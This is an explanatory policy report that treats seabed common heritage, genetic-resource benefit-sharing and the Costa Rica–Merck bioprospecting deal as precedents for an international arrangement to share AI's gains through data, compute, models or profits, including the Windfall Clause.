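# Common heritage and benefit-sharing treaties as models for sharing the gains from AI

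## What common heritage and benefit-sharing regimes are

Common heritage and benefit-sharing regimes are international arrangements that require those who profit from a resource to share part of the gain with others who have a claim on it. Since 1967, states have created or tried to create them for seabed minerals, outer space, plant and animal genes, crop seeds and viruses. They are the nearest precedents for a treaty on sharing the gains from AI. The regimes follow two legal models. Under common heritage, no state or company may own the resource, and an international body manages it for everyone. Under access and benefit-sharing (ABS), a state or community owns the resource and grants access in exchange for a share of what the user makes from it.

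### The seabed speech of 1967

Common heritage owes its place in international law largely to a speech that Arvid Pardo, the ambassador of newly independent Malta, gave to the First Committee of the UN General Assembly on 1 November 1967. He spoke for over three hours about the deep ocean floor, which nobody owned. He worried that a few states would soon be able to mine it and that existing law would let them keep it.

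The official record, the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), gives Pardo's case in detail. Manganese nodules, roughly potato-shaped lumps of metal ore, lie loose on the ocean floor at depths of 1,500 to 6,000 metres, and Pardo said they covered about a fifth of the Pacific floor. He took his quantities from a 1965 book by John Mero, *The Mineral Resources of the Sea*. On Mero's estimates, the Pacific nodules alone held enough copper for 6,000 years of world consumption at the 1960 rate and enough nickel for 150,000 years, compared with 40 and 100 years in known reserves on land. Mero also thought mining them would be profitable, because a ton would cost about $28.50 to raise, ship and process and would yield metal worth $40 to $100. A prototype mining submersible was under construction, and miners already held leases on deposits of another mineral, phosphorite,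 up to 50 miles from the nearest coast.

The law encouraged states to grab seabed. The 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf gave a coastal state rights over the adjacent seabed to a depth of 200 metres, and past that to wherever the depth "admits of the exploitation of the natural resources", so a state could claim more seabed as its technology improved. The Japanese jurist Shigeru Oda concluded that all the submerged land on earth was already part of some state's continental shelf, and the US government was using a similarly broad reading to lease tracts under several hundred fathoms of water.

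Pardo warned of a "competitive scramble" larger than the colonial division of Africa and Asia, with both mining and missile installations on the sea floor. He thought poor coastal states were deluding themselves if they hoped to gain from dividing up the seabed, because no advanced country would leave a rich deposit alone out of respect for the nominal rights of a state that couldn't mine it. Some countries also stood to lose income, because cheap seabed metal would undercut the mineral exports they depended on.

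In August, the Permanent Mission of Malta to the United Nations had already proposed a remedy in *Declaration and Treaty Concerning the Reservation Exclusively for Peaceful Purposes* (1967). It asked states to declare the seabed "a common heritage of mankind". A treaty would then bar national appropriation, keep the seabed for peaceful purposes and direct the net proceeds primarily to the development of poor countries. A new international agency would hold the seabed as trustee for all countries. Pardo did not want the General Assembly to be the trustee because he expected the technologically advanced states to reject a body in which the smallest member's vote counts as much as theirs, according to Egede and Charles (2021) in *Common Heritage of Mankind and the Deep Seabed Area beyond National Jurisdiction*.

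Others had used the phrase or similar language before Pardo. A conference of lawyers called the high seas the common heritage of all mankind in July 1967, and President Johnson had spoken in 1966 of the deep seas as "the legacy of all human beings". According to *Arvid Pardo* (Buttigieg, 2016), Peter Serracino Inglott, a priest and philosopher whom the prime minister consulted during the planning in Malta, thought that knowledge was an even clearer case of common heritage than the seabed.

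Pardo expected large-scale mining to be possible within a decade, but nearly sixty years later states are still negotiating the rules for it. His speech was more successful as diplomacy. Elisabeth Mann Borgese's introduction to Pardo's *The Common Heritage* (1975) describes what followed: a UN committee of 35 states that had grown to 91 by 1973, a 1970 General Assembly declaration that adopted the common heritage principle, and a full conference on the law of the sea that opened in December 1973. The conference produced the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) in 1982. The convention came into force in 1994, after a further agreement had rewritten the mining terms to bring in the industrial states.

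### The five elements of common heritage

UNCLOS has a name for the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, "the Area", and Article 136 makes the Area and its resources the common heritage of mankind. The International Seabed Authority (ISA) controls mining there. Cooper, in *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*, a consultant's study for the ISA, divides the principle into five elements:

- No appropriation. No state may claim sovereignty over any part of the Area, and no person or company may acquire it.
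- Common management. Mankind as a whole holds the rights to the resources, and the ISA acts on its behalf. A miner can own the nodules it has brought up, but only under the ISA's rules.
- Equitable sharing. Under Article 140 the ISA must share out "financial and other economic benefits", with particular consideration for developing states.
- Peaceful use.
- Regard for future generations, for whom the present generation holds the resources in trust.

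The duty to future generations has the weakest basis in the text. No article states it, and Egede and Charles report that lawyers infer it from the words "mankind" and "heritage". The sharing duty is explicit, but the text gives no figures for it. Article 140 lets the ISA use "any appropriate mechanism", and in July 2025 its member states were still asking the secretariat to develop the concept of a fund.

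Egede and Charles treat common heritage as an open-ended set of principles, and there is disagreement about what even the agreed ones mean. Peaceful use could rule out all military activity or only what the UN Charter forbids, and care for the environment could permit careful mining or require a moratorium. Lawyers also dispute whether mankind owns the Area or only manages it together.

Two older ideas from Roman law help with that last question. A thing that is *res nullius* belongs to nobody yet, so the first state to occupy it can become its owner. A thing that is *res communis* is open to everyone and nobody can own it, which is how the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius described the high seas in 1609. Neither idea obliges anyone to share, so a company that fishes the high seas keeps its catch. Pardo added the manager and the duty to share. Buttigieg argues that Pardo deliberately avoided the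 language of ownership because he wanted a way to use property that did not depend on anyone appropriating it first.

The principle's value also depends on where national jurisdiction ends. Pardo had spoken of the seabed beyond *present* national jurisdiction. Logue points out in *The Nepal Proposal for a Common Heritage Fund* that the 1970 declaration dropped the word "present". Over the following years, coastal states extended their claims, eventually to exclusive economic zones 200 miles wide. Those zones contained most of the ocean's known mineral wealth, especially oil and gas.

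Even then, what remained to be shared looked small. Logue cites a retired vice president of the International Nickel Company who calculated in 1972 that a charge of about 10 percent of the market value of deep-sea metals would yield 41 cents for each person in the developing countries. In 1978 Nepal proposed that coastal states pay part of their offshore mineral revenue into a common heritage fund, which one study estimated would raise $3 billion a year, but UNCLOS contains no such fund. The treaty also limits the common heritage to minerals, which excludes the genes of deep-sea organisms that later interested drug companies.

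### Access and benefit-sharing

The second model, access and benefit-sharing (ABS), starts from the opposite assumption about ownership. It comes from the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, whose secretariat describes ABS as the way users gain access to genetic resources and share the resulting benefits with the people or countries that provide them. A genetic resource is living material whose genes people can use, such as a medicinal plant or a soil microbe. The users are mostly companies and research institutes, and the providers are governments, landowners or local communities. The agreement can also cover a community's knowledge about a plant, according to *access and benefit sharing*, an entry in the glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental scientific body on biodiversity.

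Under the common heritage model, a company that wants to mine nodules from the seabed in the middle of the Pacific needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority (ISA). Once mining begins, the company pays the ISA, which distributes the money among states. Niger, which is poor and landlocked, has as good a claim to that money as any nearby island, and probably a better one than a rich coastal state.

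Now suppose a drug company wants a plant that grows in Madagascar. It needs Madagascar's permission and a contract, and if the plant yields a drug, the royalty goes to Madagascar. Niger gets nothing, however poor it is. So common heritage can direct money according to need, while ABS directs it to whoever happens to hold something useful. ABS does have one practical advantage, which is that Madagascar can refuse access until it likes the terms, at least if the plant does not also grow in another country. Niger has nothing to withhold from the seabed miner, so it depends entirely on the treaty.

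Benefits may be monetary or non-monetary. *The Nagoya Protocol on Access and Benefit-sharing*, which states added to the Convention on Biological Diversity in 2010, lists ten kinds of monetary benefit in its annex. They differ mainly in when the user pays and who bears the risk. The user pays an access fee or up-front payment before anyone knows whether the sample is worth anything, and a milestone payment when the project passes an agreed stage. A royalty is a share of the value of what the user sells, so the user owes it only if a product sells. The list also includes research funding, joint ventures, salaries, special fees for conservation trust funds, and joint ownership of patents and similar rights.

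Non-monetary benefits include research results, collaboration, training and the transfer of technology. In an example from another document by the Convention on Biological Diversity secretariat, a provider country can buy the resulting medicine at a preferential rate. One advantage is that many of these benefits do not depend on commercial success, which is rare in drug discovery. A laboratory that trains a provider country's chemists has delivered a benefit even if every compound fails. But non-monetary benefits are much harder to value, so a user can describe a modest workshop as benefit-sharing and nobody can easily show otherwise.

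When a country shares samples of a dangerous new virus, the benefit it most wants in return is quick access to vaccines. The World Health Organization (WHO) is trying to build this exchange into its Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025, through an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). States could not agree on the annex in time, and in May 2026 they gave themselves another year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). In November they repeated their commitment to finish by May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex by May*). They have yet to decide whether to exclude influenza viruses, according to a note to the draft cited in Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). Influenza already has its own sharing framework.

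### The regimes at a glance

| Resource | Instrument and year | Legal model | What users or states owe | Operating in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed minerals | UNCLOS, 1982, with the 1994 Agreement | Common heritage | Payments to the ISA, for sharing among states | In part: exploration contracts exist, the sharing fund is still a concept |
| Outer space | Outer Space Treaty, 1967; Moon Agreement, 1979 | No national appropriation (1967); common heritage (1979) | Use for the benefit of all countries, with no set payment | Treaties in force, no sharing mechanism |
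| Genetic resources | Convention on Biological Diversity, 1992; Nagoya Protocol, 2010 | ABS, by separate contracts | A fair share on agreed terms, in money or in kind | Yes |
| Crop seeds | International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, 2001 | ABS, through a common pool and a standard contract | A percentage of sales for some products, voluntary payments for others | Yes |
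| High-seas genetic resources | Agreement on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, 2023 | Pooled sharing, with common heritage among its principles | Access to samples and data; contributions to a fund | In force since January 2026, sharing machinery still under construction |
| Influenza viruses | WHO Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, 2011 | ABS, through standard contracts | Vaccines and other goods from manufacturers, plus yearly contributions | Yes |
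| Pandemic pathogens | WHO Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | ABS, through a planned WHO system | Access to vaccines, tests and treatments, on terms still open | No: annex unfinished |

All three regimes marked with a plain "yes" use some form of access and benefit-sharing (ABS). This is weaker evidence against common heritage than it looks, because the seabed regime has had no commercial mining to collect from, whereas companies were already selling seeds, drugs and vaccines when the ABS rules were introduced. A regime can also count as "operating" even if little money has moved through it.

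The designers of such a regime have to decide what to share and who owns it, establish a binding legal duty, and keep the strongest states participating. They then need a way to collect and divide payments and to trace who has used what, whether through individual contracts or a common levy. Finally, they have to get scarce goods to the people owed them and raise a fund when the expected revenue has not arrived.

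## Choosing what in AI would be shared: data, compute, models or profits

The seabed negotiators knew they were dividing manganese nodules, which can be weighed. AI has no single equivalent. A developer collects data, processes it on large numbers of specialised chips (the compute) to produce a model, and sells the use of that model, possibly at a profit. A treaty could share the data, the compute, the model or the profit.

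| Candidate | Who holds it now | Can the holder keep others out? | Does one use leave less for others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Website owners, publishers, AI companies | Hardly, for the open web; easily, for private datasets | No |
| Compute | Cloud and AI companies, mostly in the US and China | Yes | Yes, chip time is limited |
| Models | A few frontier AI developers, plus anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model | Yes, until the developer publishes the model's trained parameters (its weights) | Copying does not, but running a model uses up compute |
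| Profits | Shareholders, and the governments that tax them | Yes | Yes |

The right choice depends on the purpose of sharing. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, found that supporters have different aims. Some want faster growth in poorer countries, and money suits that aim well because the recipients can spend it on anything. Others want "technological self-determination", a country's ability to develop and regulate AI for itself, which takes chips, data and engineers. The US and China also have strategic reasons to share. A government looking for allies or export customers will prefer to offer access to its own companies' products, because it can later withdraw that access.

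### Data

Data offers the strongest moral claim of the four, but it is probably the worst basis for a payment. The largest known training sets contain more than 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), which Dennis and colleagues equate to about 128 million books. Much of this text comes from the public web, where people wrote it for other purposes. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents profit-sharing partly as compensation for this work, since the data took "centuries of human effort" to produce.

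The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Senator Bernie Sanders published in 2026, rests on the same premise. Its findings attribute AI's economic value to "humanity's collective intelligence", including books, songs, code and conversations. The bill would take half the equity of any company with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts and spend the returns on people in the United States, so a Kenyan journalist whose articles are in the same training set would get nothing.

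*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives five arguments that everyone has a claim to a share of the gains, based on human rights, the good that sharing would do, the luck of where people are born, the shared origins of knowledge, and injustice in the world economy. The argument from knowledge, which is the closest to data, is that new technology grows out of a "global tree of knowledge" that earlier generations built and that teachers, taxpayers and miners still sustain. The idea predates AI. René Cassin, who helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, regarded science as part of the common heritage of mankind.

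The philosopher Robert Nozick held that people who passively receive a public benefit do not normally have to pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers are not passive, because they gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it. It is harder to show that everyone contributed, including small children and people on remote islands. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can separate the contributions, so the practical course is to ensure everyone benefits. This is a sensible rule for a fund, but it doesn't determine how much the companies owe.

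Other claims to data are national or communal. Russia requires companies to store its citizens' personal data on servers in Russia. First Nations in Canada and Māori in New Zealand assert control over data about their people, lands and knowledge. These are mostly claims to control. Turning control into income would take something like a data trust, which licenses data to developers for a percentage of their revenue. A trust could work for data that a country can still withhold, such as hospital records or recordings of a language with little text online, but it could do little about web pages that developers have already copied.

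Paying countries according to where data originated would also favour those whose people have published the most. Payments would not depend on a country's need, just as they would not for Madagascar's plant under ABS.

### Compute

Compute is easier to divide. A donor can give chips or a fixed number of hours of cloud computing, which the recipient can use to train a model, adapt an existing one or run an application. States could also pool their compute, much as European states pool money for particle physics at CERN.

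The supply of computing power is very concentrated. Single companies dominate whole steps of chip production, as ASML does in lithography machines. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that almost half the world's data centres are in the United States. Because companies bought the chips and built the data centres, others have a weak claim to this capacity as property. Their case for a share has to rest on need or on something they offer in return.

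Recipients also need engineers and data to use the chips, and cloud access can deepen the dependence it was meant to reduce, since the provider can switch it off. The leading states have reasons to refuse, since their own developers can't use chips placed in a shared pool, and the US already restricts exports of advanced chips. Dennis and colleagues think subsidising computing time for particular developers is more feasible than helping poorer countries build chip industries.

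### Models

A model is cheap to copy but can be expensive to run. Once a developer has published the weights, it cannot take them back. If it keeps them private, it can sell access through an app or a programming interface (API) and decide which countries to serve. In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, among others, from their services.

Companies could charge less in poor countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, suggested a more ambitious approach, in which a public-private "Frontier AI Collaborative" would bring advanced models to societies without them. They compared it to Gavi, the international vaccine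 alliance. But they worried that the models could also help people do harm, and that many intended users lacked the infrastructure to benefit.

The human-rights argument applies most directly to models. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that when a technology is the only way to meet an urgent basic need, or the best feasible one, the claim of a person in need can override the owner's right to keep it exclusive. They accept that few uses of AI are yet the only way to meet such a need. Such a claim also ends once people's basic needs are met, so it could justify free access to a medical model in a country without enough doctors, but not a permanent share of an AI company's income.

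### Profits and the Windfall Clause

Sharing profits avoids handing anyone a dangerous model, and the recipients can spend the money on AI or on other needs such as clinics. People can base their claim to a share on the data argument, on the losses of workers whom AI replaces, and on the risks of AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the argument that everyone bears some of the risk from AI development and so should share the benefits.

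The best-known scheme for sharing profits is the Windfall Clause. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies voluntarily sign a binding promise to give away part of any profits on a scale without historical precedent. They used 1 percent of the world's total output as a rough threshold for a windfall. An earlier paper by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, set out illustrative brackets that work like an income tax:

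| Slice of annual profit, as a share of gross world product | Portion of that slice the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes 1 percent of its profit between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion, which is about $24 billion, and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total, $488 billion, is just under a tenth of its profit. World output is now above $100 trillion, so a company earning $100 billion a year would owe nothing.

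The legal argument for the clause depended on signing early. American directors must act in their company's interest, but courts judge a decision by what directors could expect when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed a 1 percent chance of windfall profits and estimated the expected cost of the promise at about $650 million in present value, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. The expected cost is much higher once a company thinks it has a real chance of a windfall, so the clause becomes harder to sign as a windfall becomes more likely.

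In *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*, AABoyles (2020), a user of the forecasting site Metaculus, asked whether a major AI company would commit to such a clause by 2025. The question resolved "no". OpenAI had a similar arrangement, which capped investors' returns, with the excess going to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025.

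O'Keefe and colleagues argued that the clause's main advantage over most taxes was that it could pay people in other countries. The Sanders bill would not do this, and neither would the OpenAI proposal it quotes, which calls for a fund that would give "every citizen" a stake in AI-driven growth. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has continued work on the global version with research on a "Windfall Trust" in which everyone on earth would hold a share, and the UN has discussed a global fund for AI.

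### How far the older regimes are a guide

Companies spend heavily to make AI models, whereas the nodules and the genes occur naturally. Dennis and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used to train two 2023 models cost $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra. These costs weaken the case for treating models as common heritage, because few companies would train a model that an international body would then own.

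This objection does much less to weaken the case for sharing the proceeds. Drugs are expensive to develop too, and under access and benefit-sharing (ABS) rules the company can still owe a royalty to the country that supplied the plant. In this comparison, training data corresponds to the plant and the model to the drug. Inventing something doesn't give the inventor an unlimited right to withhold it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors deserve a fair return, perhaps a large one, but reject a moral right to the whole benefit.

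States drafted the seabed rules before anyone had mining income to defend or knew how much there would be. AI companies already have revenue, as drug and seed companies did when the ABS rules arrived, so a treaty could set a charge on actual sales and collect it from the start. But companies and shareholders now know what they would lose. On balance, the revenue probably strengthens the case for a charge, since major companies did not sign the Windfall Clause even in its early years, when they had less to lose by promising.

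Because AI is concentrated in a few companies in the US and China, a fund would have only a handful of large payers to audit. That concentration also makes agreement harder, and the fund could raise little if the companies' home governments refused to take part. Madagascar can withhold its plant, but most countries have no similar leverage over an AI developer that has already copied their text.

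They have other things to bargain with. US controls on AI chips depend on cooperation from Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and safety standards work better if most states adopt them. Dennis and colleagues therefore discuss a bargain like Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers. States would get access to AI's benefits if they helped reduce its risks. This would be closer to access and benefit-sharing (ABS) than to common heritage, because each side would give something in return for what it wanted.

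AI also differs from seabed mining in that the technology itself is dangerous. Niger could receive a share of seabed revenue without making anyone less safe, but wider access to powerful models or compute could help someone build a weapon. It could also bring a lagging country close enough to the leaders to make racing them worthwhile. These risks are a reason to share money, or access that the provider can supervise, before weights or large amounts of compute. They also strengthen the claim to a share, since people who will never own stock in an AI company bear some of them.

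### Whether markets would spread the benefits anyway

A treaty may be unnecessary if AI becomes cheap enough for everyone. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model through its API cost about $18 a month, or 17 percent of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia. But Dennis and colleagues found that prices for leading models were falling rapidly, and that more efficient chips were making models of any given capability cheaper to run.

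Open-weight models have also spread widely, with hundreds of millions of downloads in more than 150 countries by early 2025. A treaty is unlikely to cut prices as quickly as they have been falling, and a badly designed one could slow the fall by taking resources from the developers responsible for it.

But people need to be online to use even a free model, and Okolo and Raji report that only 27 percent of people in low-income countries are. Access is also different from income. If a call centre in Manila loses its foreign clients to an AI service, its former employees can use excellent AI for almost nothing, but they have lost their wages, and the clients' money goes to a company abroad.

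Access also does not give a country the capacity to build or adapt AI for itself. Open weights help, because no supplier can withdraw them, but running and adapting models at scale still takes chips and skilled people. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there.

Falling prices also affect how much profit there is to share. If competition keeps prices close to cost, users get most of the gain and a levy on profits raises little. If a few companies gain lasting market power, prices and profits are higher. A profit-sharing rule would therefore collect most when the market had spread the benefits least, which is a point in its favour. It would do little for the Manila workers if competition stayed strong, because they could lose their jobs without any company making a large profit. A charge on revenue would still raise money in that case, but companies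 might pass it on in higher prices and slow the spread of cheap AI.

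## Deciding who owns the resource: genetic resources from common heritage to national sovereignty

Developing countries pushed for two successive rules on who owns plant genes. The first, declared by a UN conference in 1983, made the genes a heritage of mankind that anyone could use. The second, set by a treaty in 1992, put each state in charge of the genes inside its own borders.

### From heritage to sovereignty, 1983 to 1992

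For most of history nobody paid for plant genes. Botanists and breeders collected seeds from other countries' farms and forests and stored them in gene banks for later breeding. Scientists justified this by calling the seeds common heritage, which Ajates (2025) considers a euphemism. The collectors also ignored local customs about access, so in practice they treated the seeds as *res nullius*, owned by no one and free for the first taker.

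Treating genetic resources as common heritage was easier to defend when new varieties were also free to copy. In 1961 a group of industrial states signed the UPOV convention, which gives plant breeders exclusive rights over the varieties they develop. In 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a genetically engineered bacterium, and companies began to patent other living things. A breeder could now take a disease-resistant barley from an Ethiopian field for free, cross it into a commercial variety, and charge for the seed wherever the law protected the new variety.

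A coalition of mainly Latin American countries responded through the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the UN agency for farming. FAO's *International Undertaking on Plant Genetic Resources*, which its conference adopted in November 1983, declared that these resources are "a heritage of mankind" and should be "available without restriction". Governments would provide samples for research and breeding free of charge, on the basis of mutual exchange or on agreed terms. The definition covered traditional crops, their wild relatives, newly developed varieties and breeders' unfinished lines, so the company's barley counted as common heritage along with the Ethiopian barley.

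Industrial countries wanted to keep free access to the first kind of barley without giving up the second. Eight of them entered formal reservations to the Undertaking. UPOV, the organisation behind the breeders' convention, was asked to help draft a compromise on the disputed articles, according to one of its documents. The Undertaking was also voluntary, so nobody could force a seed company to hand over a breeding line.

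The compromise came in two resolutions in 1989. One accepted that breeders' rights were compatible with the Undertaking and added that "free access" did not mean free of charge. The other recognised farmers' rights, in return for the work of the generations who had developed the world's crops. According to Farmers' Rights' *First Meetings of the Working Group*, the idea had come up in 1986, when an FAO working group was looking for a way round the reservations. But farmers could not enforce these rights in court. The resolution vested the rights in the international community as trustee. Farmers would benefit through an international fund, but governments had yet to agree the terms of their contributions. Most of the objecting countries then joined, though the United States, Canada and Japan stayed out.

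In 1991 a third resolution made mankind's heritage "subject to" the sovereignty of states over their plant genetic resources and let breeders withhold lines still under development. The fund was still only an aspiration, and the resolution called for it to be "substantial" and "sustainable".

The Convention on Biological Diversity turned sovereignty into binding law the following year and extended it to animals and microbes. Article 3 affirms each state's sovereign right to exploit its own resources. Under Article 15, national governments decide who gets access to genetic resources. A user needs the provider country's prior informed consent (permission given before access) and mutually agreed terms (a contract setting how the two sides share the benefits). Governments must also try to make access easy for environmentally sound uses. The 2010 Nagoya Protocol added detailed procedures.

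Little of the common heritage principle remains in the treaty. Its preamble, as published on the portal InforMEA, calls the conservation of biological diversity "a common concern of humankind". This gives every country an interest in whether a forest survives, but no share of what a drug company earns from it.

Sovereignty also came too late for much of the material. Article 15 applies only to resources provided by countries of origin or by states that acquired them in accordance with the Convention. Ethiopia, for example, could set terms for new barley samples, but the Convention gave it no claim to benefits from samples already in foreign gene banks.

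### Why developing countries backed opposite rules

The developing countries' position was more consistent than it looks. Without common heritage, they would have had no claim to seabed nodules, but many valuable plants were already inside their borders. Calling those plants common heritage meant giving up control of them, and after 1989 these countries could not expect free access to the improved varieties in return.

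Two other changes made sovereignty attractive. Genetic engineering encouraged people to believe that tropical forests were full of valuable genes. Rich countries were also pressing tropical states to protect their rainforests, and many of those states resented this as interference. Owning the genes seemed to offer these states both control over their forests and an income from keeping them. Many environmental groups supported sovereignty because they hoped the income would pay for conservation.

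One argument for keeping common ownership was that it gives every country a claim and allows a single authority to charge all users the same price. But that authority needs enough power to collect the money. The International Seabed Authority (ISA) can refuse a company a mining contract, whereas FAO had no comparable power over a seed company. National ownership needs no world authority, but a government's power to refuse access gives it little leverage if the company can go to another country instead.

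Even some critics of free collection worried about the change to national sovereignty. In *Conservationists or corsairs*, Kloppenburg and Rodriguez predicted in 1992 that governments would try to maximise their own income instead of cooperating with their neighbours. They also thought rich countries would be less willing to pay into a fund for farmers if their companies were already paying under separate contracts. A national government could also keep the money instead of passing it on to the farmers and indigenous peoples who had looked after the plants.

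### The Merck agreement with Costa Rica

In September 1991, before the Convention, the American drug company Merck made a contract with INBio that convinced many governments they could sell access. INBio was a private non-profit institute founded two years earlier to catalogue Costa Rica's species and find uses for them. It would supply extracts from plants, insects and microbes, and Merck would have the exclusive right to develop products from them. In return, Merck provided $1.14 million over two years for research and sampling, technical help and a royalty on any product, according to Utne Reader's *Pharmaceutical Giant Shares the Wealth*.

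INBio kept the royalty rate secret at first. Kloppenburg and Rodriguez reported that public pressure had forced it to reveal a rate of 5 percent, although in 2007 Lesser and Krattiger still described it as undisclosed. INBio promised the environment ministry 10 percent of the research budget and half of any royalties, to spend on conservation.

INBio's leaders hoped for much more than the first payment. They suggested that bioprospecting, the search for commercially useful compounds and genes in wild species, could yield 10 to 20 major drugs and bring in more each year than "the 300 million dollars we normally get from coffee". These forecasts appear in *Amid controversy and irony, Costa Rica's INBio surrenders biodiversity collections and lands* (Hammond, 2015), a critical account for the campaign group Third World Network. At a 5 percent royalty, matching coffee income would have required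 $6 billion a year in sales of products from Costa Rican samples.

Merck renewed the agreement three times, and its research in Costa Rica ended in 1999. By then INBio had signed similar agreements with other companies and universities. INBio's founder, Gámez, in *The Link Between Biodiversity and Sustainable Development*, added up what all of them had brought in after twelve years:

| Benefit from all INBio's research agreements | Amount after about twelve years |
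|---|---|
| Total research budgets | About $10.8 million |
| Up-front payments to the environment ministry | Over $600,000 |
| Research spending passed to two universities and a conservation area | Over $2 million |
| Milestone payments, which INBio split equally with the ministry | About $600,000 |
| Royalties | None |

Gámez still expected some products to reach the market within a few years. The work with Merck had led to more than 27 patent filings by 2004. *El INBio* (Gámez, Obando and Zamora, 2024), a retrospective by people who had worked at INBio, lists milestone payments and patents among the benefits, but no royalties. In 2011 Merck gave away its library of natural compounds.

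INBio ran out of money. In 2015 it handed a collection of about 3.5 million specimens to the state, and the government agreed to buy INBio's biodiversity theme park for about $9.35 million. Hammond treats the collapse as proof that separate contracts with companies do not work. Gámez and colleagues blame falling foreign aid, the park's debt and the government's refusal to support the institute. They are defending their own work, but their explanation is more convincing because bioprospecting had made up only 11 to 17 percent of INBio's budget. The missing royalties are much better evidence against the contracts than the closure is.

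Costa Rica gained lasting benefits from the agreements. INBio trained chemists, equipped laboratories and built a library of 24,000 extracts, and its experience helped shape the country's 1998 biodiversity law. Companies and other partners paid for much of this through research budgets, which were worth far more to Costa Rica than the much-publicized royalty clause.

### Why the samples were cheap

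Part of the explanation is that drug discovery rarely succeeds. Lesser and Krattiger work through an illustrative contract in which one sample in 12,000 leads to a drug, and the drug has $500 million in lifetime sales. A 5 percent royalty would be $25 million, or about $2,000 per sample, but the money arrives ten years later. At a discount rate of 15 percent a year, which reflects how much a poor country loses by waiting, each sample's expected royalty is worth only about $500 today.

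The country also takes most of the risk. If each sample has an independent 1-in-12,000 chance of success, a country that supplies 12,000 samples still has about a 37 percent chance of finding nothing. It can ask for more money up front, but the company will then offer a lower royalty. In Lesser and Krattiger's example, raising the collection fee from $50 to $200 per sample cuts the royalty to 3 percent and reduces the total value of a sample from $550 to $500.

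Competition among countries pushes the price down further. The economist R. David Simpson explains in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Trouble with Ecosystem Services* that nobody will pay much for samples from Costa Rica if equally promising ones are available from Nicaragua, Bolivia, Cameroon or Malaysia. The sellers may not even need the same species, because different organisms can produce the same useful compound.

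Resources for the Future's *Biodiversity Prospecting* points out that if useful compounds are so rare that no two species are likely to share one, any particular species is also unlikely to contain one. A country therefore does not necessarily gain from useful compounds being rare. Suppose a company can test 1,000 species and needs only one success. A given species is indispensable only if it works and the other 999 fail. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of working, the probability of that is less than 1 in 2 million, because some other species will almost certainly work. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance, the probability is about 1 in 100,000. At the most favourable odds, which lie between these two, it is about 1 in 2,700.

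Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, calculated an upper limit on what one additional species is worth to drug research. The limit was modest even under favourable assumptions, and drastically lower under slightly different ones.

This argument applies to untested samples. Once a company has found a promising compound in a particular plant and needs more of it, the country that has the plant is in a much stronger position. By then, however, the contract has usually fixed the royalty, and the company may be able to make the compound in a laboratory.

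A country can also sell goods and services that are scarcer than raw plant material. INBio offered identified samples, prepared extracts and the work of local scientists, which probably explains why companies kept signing agreements with it. Kursar (2006) concluded that countries gain little or nothing by exporting samples for others to study. Merck's large first payment had nevertheless led other biodiversity-rich countries to expect similar sums.

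Few companies came forward to pay for access to genetic resources. Colombia approved 90 access contracts out of 199 requests between 2003 and 2016, but signed only one for commercial research, according to Global Issues' *Concern over Profit-Oriented Approach to Biodiversity in Latin America* (2016). Costa Rica, which had longer experience, issued 49 bioprospecting permits from 2004. These numbers are far from what an industry on the scale of coffee would produce, though they don't show whether the cause was weak demand, slow paperwork or high asking prices.

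National ownership still brought Costa Rica more than the free exchange and possible fund that the Undertaking had offered. The comparison is partly unfair to common ownership, because FAO never had the power to charge for genes, and nobody knows what a gene authority with the ISA's powers would have collected. Provider countries could also have kept their sovereignty and agreed on a minimum price, but any country that undercut the others would have won the contracts. A government licensing hospital records to AI developers could similarly lose the sale to a neighbour with similar records. States went back to a common pool for major food crops in the 2001 Plant Treaty, this time with a standard contract that requires some users to pay.

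## Making a duty to share bind: the Outer Space Treaty and national space-resource laws

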